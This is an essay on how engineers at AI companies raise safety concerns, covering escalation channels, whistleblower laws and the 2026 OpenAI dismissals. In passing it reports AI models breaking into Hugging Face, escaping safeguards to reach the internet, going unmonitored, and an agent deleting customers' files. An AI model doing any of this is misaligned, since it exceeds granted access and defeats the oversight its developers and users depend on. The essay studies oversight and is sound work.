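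In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that engineers and managers had together come to accept damage to the shuttle's seals over several years. After each flight that returned safely, they treated a little more damage as normal. The engineers had agreed to those earlier launches, which made it harder to explain why Challenger's final launch was different. An AI company could likewise come to accept its models breaking a minor rule if this happens in every round of tests and nothing bad follows.

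### The warnings about monitoring at OpenAI

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (New York Times, September 2026), Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported that two employees had e-mailed top executives months before the break-in to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to the longer version in DT Next. The employees said that OpenAI added no further security measures.

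The headline uses the word "ignored", but "overruled" is more accurate because the executives gave an answer and a reason. The engineers' e-mails went straight to the top, so their concern was hardly filtered. If the account is right, these engineers did most of what an engineer can do by raising a specific problem early with people who could fix it, but the executives put the release date first.

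OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the newspaper that the company was committed to safety and took any report or concern seriously. He said it had internal channels for safety issues, had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in its research and testing, though he acknowledged a "need to move faster". The newspaper disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. Its reporters saw the messages, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from employees who spoke anonymously.

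The report does not describe the monitoring the two employees wanted in enough detail to know whether it would have caught these models in time to prevent the break-in. There is some evidence that it might have failed. In September OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had got past new safeguards and reached the internet, and a review of earlier activity found unauthorised access that nobody had noticed. But even a monitor with only a one in four chance of stopping the attack would probably have justified a short delay to the tests.

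The executives' decision is easier to judge by the reason they gave at the time, which was the schedule. They reportedly did not say that the models were harmless or that more monitoring would be useless. They may have had other reasons that are not in the messages. Dozens of similar warnings that year may also have come to nothing, but outsiders hear mostly about the ones that turn out to be right.

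OpenAI employees also told the reporters that colleagues had raised similar worries for months, and that the company brushed them aside or acted too slowly. Some outside researchers had the same experience. Patrick Wardle's team at the Objective-See Foundation, a security non-profit, found a flaw that exposed ChatGPT users' private chats on a compromised device. The team's report to OpenAI's official programme for such flaws made no progress at first. It reached the right engineers only after Wardle contacted friends at the company and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, who responded readily. Contacting them directly probably worked because it bypassed the programme's queue.

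Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who said staff had been raising concerns about operational security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. They thought outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily. They told the company's top leaders and its board, and some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. In NDTV's longer version of the story, a company spokesperson answered that OpenAI invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme was working.

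These warnings reached the top of the company, so removing layers of management would have made no difference. In August 2026 an executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to its security infrastructure, according to one of NDTV's sources. The Hugging Face break-in had happened the month before. The timing suggests that the break-in prompted the move after years of argument had failed to, although the earlier warnings may have helped OpenAI see what needed fixing.

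Executives do sometimes side with their researchers. DT Next reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' security concerns. But those researchers had test results to show, whereas the e-mails about monitoring had warned of something that had not yet happened.

### Researchers and executives in November 2026

By late 2026 the disagreement at the leading companies had spread well beyond monitoring. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies and reported that many employees no longer believed their employers could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees said executives had lost touch with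 how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

The executives had clearly heard about the danger, because they were talking about it in public. Sam Altman had praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Anthropic's alignment lead had warned that development was becoming too fast to keep safe, quoting an essay by the company's chief executive. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt its own interests. It had already delayed training a recent model so that it could improve security.

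The two sides seem to agree that the danger is real but disagree about how large it is and what to give up because of it. The two dozen sources are a small share of the staff at companies with thousands of employees, and some of them worked at neither company. People who are alarmed also have more reason to call a reporter.

Feynman could compare the engineers' estimate of the chance of a shuttle failure, 1 in 100, with the managers' 1 in 100,000. Mills's sources and the companies' spokespeople gave no such figures, so an outsider cannot tell whether their estimates differ by a factor of two or a thousand. Executives may also be weighing things that a researcher rarely sees, such as what a competitor would do with a six-month lead. Still, a researcher who thinks training should stop is challenging the purpose of the company, and the software engineers Widder and colleagues studied found that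 kind of concern the hardest to get resolved.

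## Choosing a channel inside or outside the company

An engineer whose manager has dropped or rejected a concern can still raise it through another channel, such as a hotline or a regulator. Channels differ in who hears the concern, what that person can do about it, and how likely the engineer is to face retaliation, or punishment for raising it. Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company. The law often protects whistleblowers, but usually only if they report certain kinds of problem to certain people.

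### From the manager to the press

| Channel | What they can do | Anonymity | Main risk | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Fix small problems, change the team's plans | None | A worse review | The date for a decision passes without one |
| Manager's manager | Overrule the manager, provide time or staff | None | The manager feels bypassed | The answer only repeats the manager's view |
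| Safety team | Check the fault, add it to the evidence on a release | Little | Friction with the product team | The team agrees but cannot change the decision |
| Formal reporting line | Investigate, or pass the concern to senior staff | Usually available | Delay, or colleagues guessing who reported | The case closes without an answer to the evidence |
| Board committee | Question executives, delay a release | Depends on the route | Executives' anger | The committee will not act before the danger arrives |
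| Regulator | Investigate, enforce the law | Often available | Retaliation, a slow response | The regulator has no power over the problem |
| Press | Make the concern public | Depends on the reporter and the traces the engineer leaves | Dismissal or a lawsuit | Usually the last resort |

Engineers should take most concerns to their manager first, because the manager can often fix a problem the same day and can ask questions that are awkward to ask through a hotline. If the manager refuses to act and gives no reason that addresses the evidence, the concern is worth taking to the manager's manager. Telling the manager beforehand preserves more goodwill, and attaching the original memo keeps the concern from being softened in the retelling.

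The safety team can give a second opinion, and its members may have seen the same fault in other models. Asking them is routine at most companies, so an engineer who is unsure whether a fault is real might start there.

A formal reporting line usually leads to compliance staff, who check that the company follows the law and its own rules. They can open a case but may know little about the model. Reporting software can hide the sender's name, but the report's contents may reveal it. If only four people have seen a test result, an anonymous report that quotes it has four possible authors, and colleagues will suspect whoever complained about the result in last week's meeting. Leaving the result out protects the engineer but makes the report easier to dismiss.

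Directors can overrule executives, but they meet only occasionally, and going to them can be risky. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that Leopold Aschenbrenner accused OpenAI of firing him on a pretext because he had taken security concerns to the board. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) gives leaking as the reported reason for the firing.

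A regulator has legal powers that nobody inside the company has, but can seldom do much about a danger that doesn't break the law. Journalists can report on a danger even if it is legal, and publicity can make a company act when it has ignored everyone else. But publicity can't be undone, and engineers who talk to reporters usually have less legal protection than those who use any other channel.

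Engineers don't have to follow this order. Someone who believes that people could die next week, or that the manager is hiding the evidence, has good reason to skip several steps. Starting inside the company is not always safe. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) cites research by Kohn and colleagues which found that over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally.

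That figure does not show that internal reports are riskier, because most people report internally first. Suppose 1,000 employees raise concerns, 950 internally and 50 externally, and employers punish 100 of them, 90 of whom reported internally. The risk is then 90 in 950, or about 9 per cent, for internal reports and 10 in 50, or 20 per cent, for external ones.

### The 2024 "right to warn" letter

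Until 2024, people leaving OpenAI could lose a lot of money by speaking out. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, even though refusing put nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned at risk. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on its exit terms.

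Kokotajlo was one of 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, who published an open letter in June 2024 calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because the risks the employees feared were not yet illegal.

Platformer found the allegations thin. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. But Platformer pointed out that the agreements might explain the lack of detail. Outsiders can't easily tell whether people have nothing specific to report or have promised not to report it.

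OpenAI responded that it already had an anonymous hotline and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, that the company's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. US senator Chuck Grassley then wrote to Sam Altman, worried that the agreements might be stifling reports to regulators (Grassley, 2024). According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the dispute over the exit terms helped persuade lawmakers that AI companies' staff needed their own whistleblower law. Grassley introduced a bill the following May.

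### What the companies' policies promise

OpenAI now publishes its full Raising Concerns Policy, last revised on 12 January 2026. The policy covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It divides concerns into two kinds, which the company handles very differently (OpenAI, 2026).

The first kind is misconduct, such as fraud, harassment or an intentional breach of the company's AI safety policies. Staff can report it to a manager, Compliance, human resources, Legal or the Integrity Line, a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, checks the investigators for conflicts of interest, and normally sends an update within 30 days. In some cases, including those involving retaliation, it may ask the person 30 to 45 days after the investigation ends whether anyone has punished them.

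OpenAI's policy defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. It encourages staff to raise these concerns in normal discussions first, because judging them takes a lot of context, but staff can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance then asks experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also conclude that the company has made a business decision with the appropriate people involved, and take the concern no further.

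OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. Compliance tells an anonymous reporter when the review has ended, but the policy sets no deadline for reviewing a safety concern, so the launch may happen before the review ends. The review mainly checks whether the decision went through the proper process, so a bad decision can pass. For example, the executives who turned down better monitoring in early 2026 because of the release schedule had the authority to decide and had read the warnings.

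Suppose an engineer discovers that a team has skipped a test required by OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. If the team forgot the test, this is a safety concern. If the team knew about the requirement and skipped the test to meet a launch date, it may also be misconduct, which leads to an investigation and a 30-day update. An engineer with evidence that the team skipped the test deliberately should therefore include it in the report.

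According to OpenAI, nobody can use the Integrity Line's metadata to identify an anonymous reporter, and Compliance can send the reporter questions through the line without learning who they are. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) also prohibited staff from trying to identify anonymous reporters. The main text of the 2026 version does not include that prohibition, but it still bans retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone. It does not count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation, so people could disagree about whether a bad review that follows a concern is retaliatory.

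Under OpenAI's revised policy, staff can take concerns to an outside authority, such as the SEC, Congress or the California attorney general, without telling the company. The policy doesn't include journalists among these authorities, and it lists media leaks as an example of misconduct. When OpenAI announced the policy, it distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which its confidentiality agreements still forbid except in legally protected disclosures.

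Anthropic's published procedure is narrower, covering only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and leaving other misconduct to separate policies that the company had not published, according to AIWI. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer, and staff can file them anonymously through a tool run by an outside company, NAVEX. Some outside research partners and evaluators also appear able to use it.

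Less is public about the other large developers. xAI appears to have told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had a whistleblowing policy but kept it private because it applied only to xAI employees (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). Google, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta have public codes of conduct that ban retaliation and tell staff how to report misconduct. These are general codes for very large workforces, and they give an engineer little idea of who would judge a concern about a model.

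Engineers at these companies can look up the internal policy before they need it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) contains useful questions to ask about a policy, such as who receives reports and whether former employees and contractors get fewer channels or less protection than current employees. Even a generous policy may be hard to enforce. AIWI notes that internal policies usually create no legal rights, and that most US technology companies reserve the right to dismiss staff at will.

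### California's SB 53

This is general legal information, and a court may treat a particular engineer's case differently. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was written partly to protect people who warn about AI. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and adds duties for "large" ones with yearly revenue above $500 million. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both conditions in January 2026, although others may have met them since.

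The law gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a model causing death or injury after its developer loses control of it. A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk" even if nobody has broken the law. The report can go outside the company, to the state attorney general or a federal authority, or stay inside it, with a manager or another covered employee who has authority to investigate.

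But the legal definition of a catastrophic risk, reproduced by FindLaw, requires a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: help someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that encouraged suicide in hundreds of separate conversations would probably not count.

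Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Under the text published by FindLaw, the company must send anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation and any action taken. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except those accused in the report. For covered employees at OpenAI, the monthly updates provide some of what the company's own policy leaves out.

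Employees outside the covered group can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law. SB 53 turned several safety promises into legal duties. Large frontier developers must follow their published safety frameworks and not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A product engineer who reasonably believes the company is breaking its own framework can therefore tell the attorney general, even if courts decide that "covered employee" means only the safety team.

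Contractors are the largest group left out of the whistleblower protections in California's AI safety law, although companies often hire them to test models. Early drafts covered contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as all employees, but the legislature removed them in the final amendment, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. LawAI thinks some contractors who work full-time for one company might persuade a court that they are employees.

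An employee who sues for retaliation must show that the protected report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons without the report. This burden on the company matters because motives are hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

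The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, which a company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in in under 11 minutes. A lawsuit is a bigger threat, since a court can award damages and legal fees and can block the engineer's firing while the case continues.

### Protection in the European Union and the US bill

The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models report a suspected breach of the AI Act, the EU's law on AI, to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. People who report can stay anonymous and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and managers among the eligible users. Feedback should come within three to six months, which is too slow to stop a launch planned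 for next week.

The AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The EU's Whistleblower Directive began to protect reports of AI Act breaches the same month, although some member states may take longer to apply this, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The directive covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees.

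In limited cases, the Directive also protects people who go to the press. OpenAI's appendix for EU staff lists three: the company or an authority has failed to act in time on an earlier report, there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence. But the Directive works through European national laws, so it may not protect the job of an engineer in San Francisco who uses the AI Office's tool. It also covers only dangers that involve a breach of EU law.

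US federal law has no equivalent. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the main whistleblower statute covers government employees, while protections for private-sector staff mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. They raise the hypothetical case of an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned the government. It is unclear whether the law would have protected that employee.

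The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025, would fill much of this gap. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal an advanced model, or a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. It has no 50-person threshold. Reports could go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress or someone with authority inside the company. A person who won a case would get their job back and double the lost pay, and an employment contract could not waive these rights or require private arbitration first.

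Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed a nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not settled by mid-November, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. If neither the bill nor the amendment passes before the current Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce the proposal in the next one.

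Two members of the House of Representatives released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. It would protect whistleblowers and override state rules on AI development for three years, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Depending on the final wording, engineers might gain federal protection but lose some of what SB 53 gives them.

The gaps are easiest to see with particular engineers.

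| Who reports what | California law | EU law | US bill, if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety-team employee in San Francisco tells the attorney general that a model could help people make a biological weapon | Probably protected | Probably not | Protected if the company has not responded properly |
| A contractor in San Francisco makes the same report | Probably not | Probably not | Protected on the same condition |
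| A product engineer at OpenAI in San Francisco tells the attorney general that the company is breaking its published safety framework | Protected | Probably not | Only if this breaks federal law or leaves a serious danger |
| A contractor in Paris tells the AI Office about a breach of the AI Act | No | Protected, if France has applied the change | Unclear |
| An engineer in San Francisco tells a manager that an agent deletes customers' files | Only if this breaks a law | Probably not | Probably not |

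All these rows assume that the engineer reasonably believes the report. The last one is the most ordinary concern and has the least protection.

### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three researchers who worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions. All three had recently posted about the dangers of AI. In September Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but "very happy" that he was allowed to say so, according to an AFP report in The Standard.

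The researchers gave their side on 8 October. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks and had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. In his account, quoted in the Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He wrote that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

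Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied leaking any. He had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable. In an open letter to OpenAI's board members and safety bodies, the fired researchers wrote that he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. They also denied leaking information about OpenAI's less monitorable models to The Information.

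Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's e-mail. According to her account in Financial Express, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and once she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it. IT did not, and her phone mixed the executive's messages with her own. She opened a sensitive one by mistake, told the executive immediately and asked IT again to remove her access.

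OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found breaches of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. METR declined to comment. OpenAI gave no more specific reasons, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), and said it generally keeps employment matters private.

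According to thezvi, most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, partly because of earlier disputes at OpenAI. There are reasons to suspect the company. It dismissed three outspoken safety researchers at about the same time. Two of them had helped investigate its most embarrassing incident, and by their account it gave them only vague reasons. But OpenAI staff had criticised the company in public for months without losing their jobs, and a company with strong evidence for a dismissal may have legal reasons not to publish it.

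The three cases may have different explanations. Wang admits opening the e-mail but disputes how serious it was, while the other two deny sharing anything improperly. Both sides could also be partly right, because a company might overlook small breaches by most employees but punish someone it finds troublesome for them, which would be retaliation even though the breach was real.

OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which were to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, keep its models' reasoning monitorable, and allow open discussion with outside researchers. Agreeing in public takes little effort. The researchers had also asked for a clear statement of how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would be easier to check. Without one, colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong may stop talking to evaluators.

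### Talking to evaluators and handling documents

Permission to talk to an evaluator may not include permission to share everything the evaluator asks about. An engineer with Korbak's job would be safer with written instructions listing which topics and documents can be shared and who can approve exceptions. They might allow, for example, sharing logs from a particular incident but not the design of the next model. Encouragement from a director or an executive may not be enough if someone else is responsible for the information policy. These questions about permission will come up more often as companies bring in outside evaluators.

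Neither SB 53's protection for covered employees nor the US bill lists private evaluators among the people who can receive a protected report. A safety engineer might therefore be protected when reporting a danger to the attorney general, but not when reporting it to METR without permission. LawAI points out that SB 53 does not protect the evaluators from retaliation either.

Deciding what to do with documents is harder. Under OpenAI's policy, taking documents outside its IT system is theft unless the law protects it, and using unapproved communication channels is misconduct. Other companies probably have similar rules. An engineer who forwards a safety memo to a personal account to keep a copy may give the employer a legitimate reason for dismissal, which the employer would need to prove in a retaliation case under SB 53. But an engineer who keeps everything on the company's systems can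 lose access within minutes. Korbak said a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

An engineer who sends a concern in writing to more than one person with authority leaves dated copies inside the company, which a court can order it to produce. The engineer can also put permissions and mistakes in writing, for instance by emailing IT to remove access that is no longer needed. Before copying anything, it is worth asking a lawyer who does not work for the company which documents the law allows an employee to keep or hand over. A regulator often doesn't need the documents at first, so the engineer can describe the danger, say which test revealed it, when it ran and who has the results, and leave the regulator to demand them.

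## Refusing, leaving and acting together

An engineer who has tried the available channels without success can still refuse to do the work, resign, or join colleagues in putting pressure on the company. All of these make the concern harder for the company to ignore, but how much harder depends on who acts and what they ask for.

An engineer who refuses a task usually hopes to keep their job. Refusing often fails because the manager gives the task to someone else, as happened when an engineer in Widder and colleagues' study turned down a contract. It works better when few people could take over. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that a group of influential engineers in Google's cloud division had refused to build a security feature that would have helped the company win military contracts, and that Google postponed it. Even so, anyone who refuses risks losing their job.

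### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the classic account of how people respond when they are unhappy with an organisation. They can leave (exit), or complain and try to change it (voice). Loyalty is an attachment that stops people from leaving at the first disappointment, so their attempts to change the organisation have time to work.

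The possibility of leaving can make an engineer's concerns more persuasive. The threat is most convincing when the engineer clearly wants to stay but will go if nothing changes. A manager has little reason to listen to someone who could never leave. Someone who would leave over anything is also unpersuasive, because the manager expects to lose them whatever happens.

Exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about a problem are often the first to leave. In Hirschman's example, the customers who would have complained most about the Nigerian railways' bad service switched to lorries, and the managers hardly felt the loss because public money covered it.

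Suppose four engineers on a team would object to a dangerous launch, and the team lead reconsiders only if at least three people object. Two of the four resign in frustration, and the company replaces them with people who don't share the worry. The remaining two are too few to make the team lead reconsider.

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported in August that many researchers who worked on the safety of future, more powerful systems had left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left himself, estimated that nearly half of them had gone. OpenAI replied that "rigorous debate" about AI's risks was crucial, but it now had fewer people to argue for caution. Had those researchers stayed, they might have changed the executives' decision to turn down better monitoring in 2026, though nobody can know.

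Hirschman also noticed that people can't fully leave an organisation whose harm reaches everyone. A customer can escape the problems of a bad make of car if they stop buying it, but an engineer who resigns because they fear a catastrophe is still exposed to it. The engineer's real choice is therefore between objecting from inside and objecting from outside.

### When a threat to leave works

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) uses a two-part definition of bargaining power: how much the other side loses if you fail to agree, and how well you can bear your own losses. When an engineer and a company fail to agree, the company mostly loses time.

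Suppose some engineers threaten to leave unless the company delays a launch. If executives care only about speed, they should agree when

*n × w × p > d*

Here *n* is the number of engineers, *w* is the weeks of progress the company loses for each one who leaves, *p* is the chance that each really will leave, and *d* is the delay they want, in weeks. The table uses invented numbers and a four-week delay.

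| Who threatens to leave | Weeks lost per person | Chance of leaving | Expected loss | Do executives agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer who is easy to replace | 0.1 | 50% | 0.05 weeks | No |
| One specialist | 1 | 50% | 0.5 weeks | No |
| Ten specialists | 1 | 50% | 5 weeks | Yes |
| Ten specialists who seem to be bluffing | 1 | 10% | 1 week | No |

A specialist acting alone could secure a delay of up to three days, which may be enough to rerun a test, but not a delay of a month. Having scarce skills therefore gives an individual some influence over small requests, while large ones require a group.

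Real executives may also refuse because giving in would encourage more threats, or agree because the engineers have convinced them. Losing ten people at once may also do far more than ten times the harm of losing one, if nobody else understands the system they ran.

### Do AI workers have bargaining power?

Belfield argued in 2020 that AI workers have power over their employers. He quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who said that researchers "individually have a lot of power" because there are too few of them. Companies couldn't easily replace them or keep operating with very few staff. Large technology companies also needed the public's goodwill, since they sell to consumers. AI workers also seemed willing to leave. In a small survey of British technology workers, 16 per cent of those in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent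 of technology workers overall.

Belfield also saw weaknesses. Few technology workers belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements kept many workers quiet even after they left. He expected the supply of trained people to grow, and wondered whether newcomers would share the outlook of a community whose members had attended the same small conferences for years.

Four years later, leading researchers were still scarce. In May 2024 Fortune (2024) reported pay packages of up to $10 million, and described Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to a similar job at Anthropic as a sign that companies might have to compete for such people on safety. But the companies have grown, and most of their thousands of employees are much easier to replace than Leike.

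AI may now be weakening their position further. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models write most of the code at major AI companies. If a colleague with a team of coding agents can take over a specialist's work twice as quickly, *w* falls from 1 to 0.5, and it takes 17 specialists instead of 9 to win the four-week delay.

The opposite could happen to people who direct the agents and judge their output. If five people now do the work of 25, each departure removes a fifth of the team instead of a twenty-fifth. Safety testers might belong to this group, because a company shouldn't rely on a model to check itself. But a tester's departure delays a launch only if the company's release criteria require the test. If they don't, the company may even launch sooner without the tester.

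### What leaving costs the engineer

How much an engineer would lose by leaving affects whether a threat to leave is believable. Foreign workers in the US on the common H-1B visa generally have up to 60 days after their job ends to find another employer, change their immigration status or leave the country. Their spouses' and children's right to stay usually depends on the same job. Parents may also lose the family's health insurance.

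Employees who resign may also give up shares. Companies often promise an employee shares that vest, or become the employee's property, over about four years. Someone who is promised $2 million of shares that vest evenly over four years and resigns after one year gives up $1.5 million. Long-serving employees have more savings to live on if they leave, and a stock market listing makes it easier for them to sell the shares they already own. But the listing also gives them a reason to dislike anything that lowers the share price.

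Executives know all this and may discount a threat from someone whose visa depends on the company. A group can partly solve the problem by letting colleagues with savings and secure immigration status speak publicly while others help gather evidence.

### Three collective actions

| Action | Number | Demand | Result | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Project Maven protest, 2018 | About 3,000 at first | Stop working on a military AI project | Google did not renew the contract | Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025 |
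| OpenAI staff letter, November 2023 | More than 700 of about 770 | Reinstate the chief executive and replace the board | The chief executive returned within days | He was still in charge in late 2026 |
| Letter on pacing AI, July 2026 | More than 1,200 within a day or so | US support for tools to slow AI development if necessary | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | Too early to say |

Project Maven used AI to analyse military drone footage. Google's involvement became public in March 2018, and the employees' open letter followed in April. In June Google said it would not renew the contract and published AI principles that ruled out weapons. According to Belfield, Google also dropped out of the bidding for a large military cloud contract that October. Google's managers had wanted military work, so this is good evidence that staff pressure changed a decision.

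The protesters got Google to stop working on Maven, but the project continued. AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Layoffs and Automated Warfare* reports that by 2026 it was using a model made by Anthropic. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI to select and attack targets autonomously, so the Pentagon cancelled its contract and eventually reached an agreement with OpenAI that allowed this use. Staff can keep their own employer out of a project, but the customer can still use another supplier if one is available.

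Google's staff also had to keep objecting to new projects. In August 2018 they learned of Dragonfly, a secret plan for a censored Chinese search engine, and wrote another open letter. Belfield quotes two of them, who complained that employees could not be the only safeguard and called their efforts "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

The OpenAI letter was the most powerful of the three. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. In the letter, nearly all the staff threatened to resign and join Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. In the formula above, *n* was almost the whole company and *p* was unusually high, because Microsoft's offer made leaving much less risky. The board could not have run OpenAI without them. Investors and Microsoft also wanted Altman back, and a planned sale of employees' shares was at risk, so many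 signers had financial as well as principled reasons to sign.

The signers used their power against the one body that could overrule the chief executive, and they were not demanding more safety. The episode shows that engineers can defeat a formal authority when almost all of them agree, but a safety concern that would cost every signer money might not unite them in the same way.

The July 2026 signers had much less in common. They worked at nearly a dozen companies, and their letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research, as Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. The letter asked only for the ability to slow down later, although Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* described it as a call to slow down. Because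 the letter required nothing of their companies, executives such as Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were able to sign it.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi estimates from LinkedIn's employee numbers that, by the evening of 28 July, the letter had been signed by 9.8 per cent of staff at Anthropic (546 of 5,567), 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. These figures understate the letter's weight because an unusual number of the signers were senior, but they are still far below the 90 per cent or more of OpenAI's staff who signed a letter in 2023.

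A letter with modest demands can help people discover that their colleagues agree with them. According to Gold, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at another AI company, wrote in a comment with his signature that the letter helped create "common knowledge" that the industry may need to coordinate. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that it was striking that so many employees of rival companies agreed. The letter might have made engineers who thought they were alone readier to speak up.

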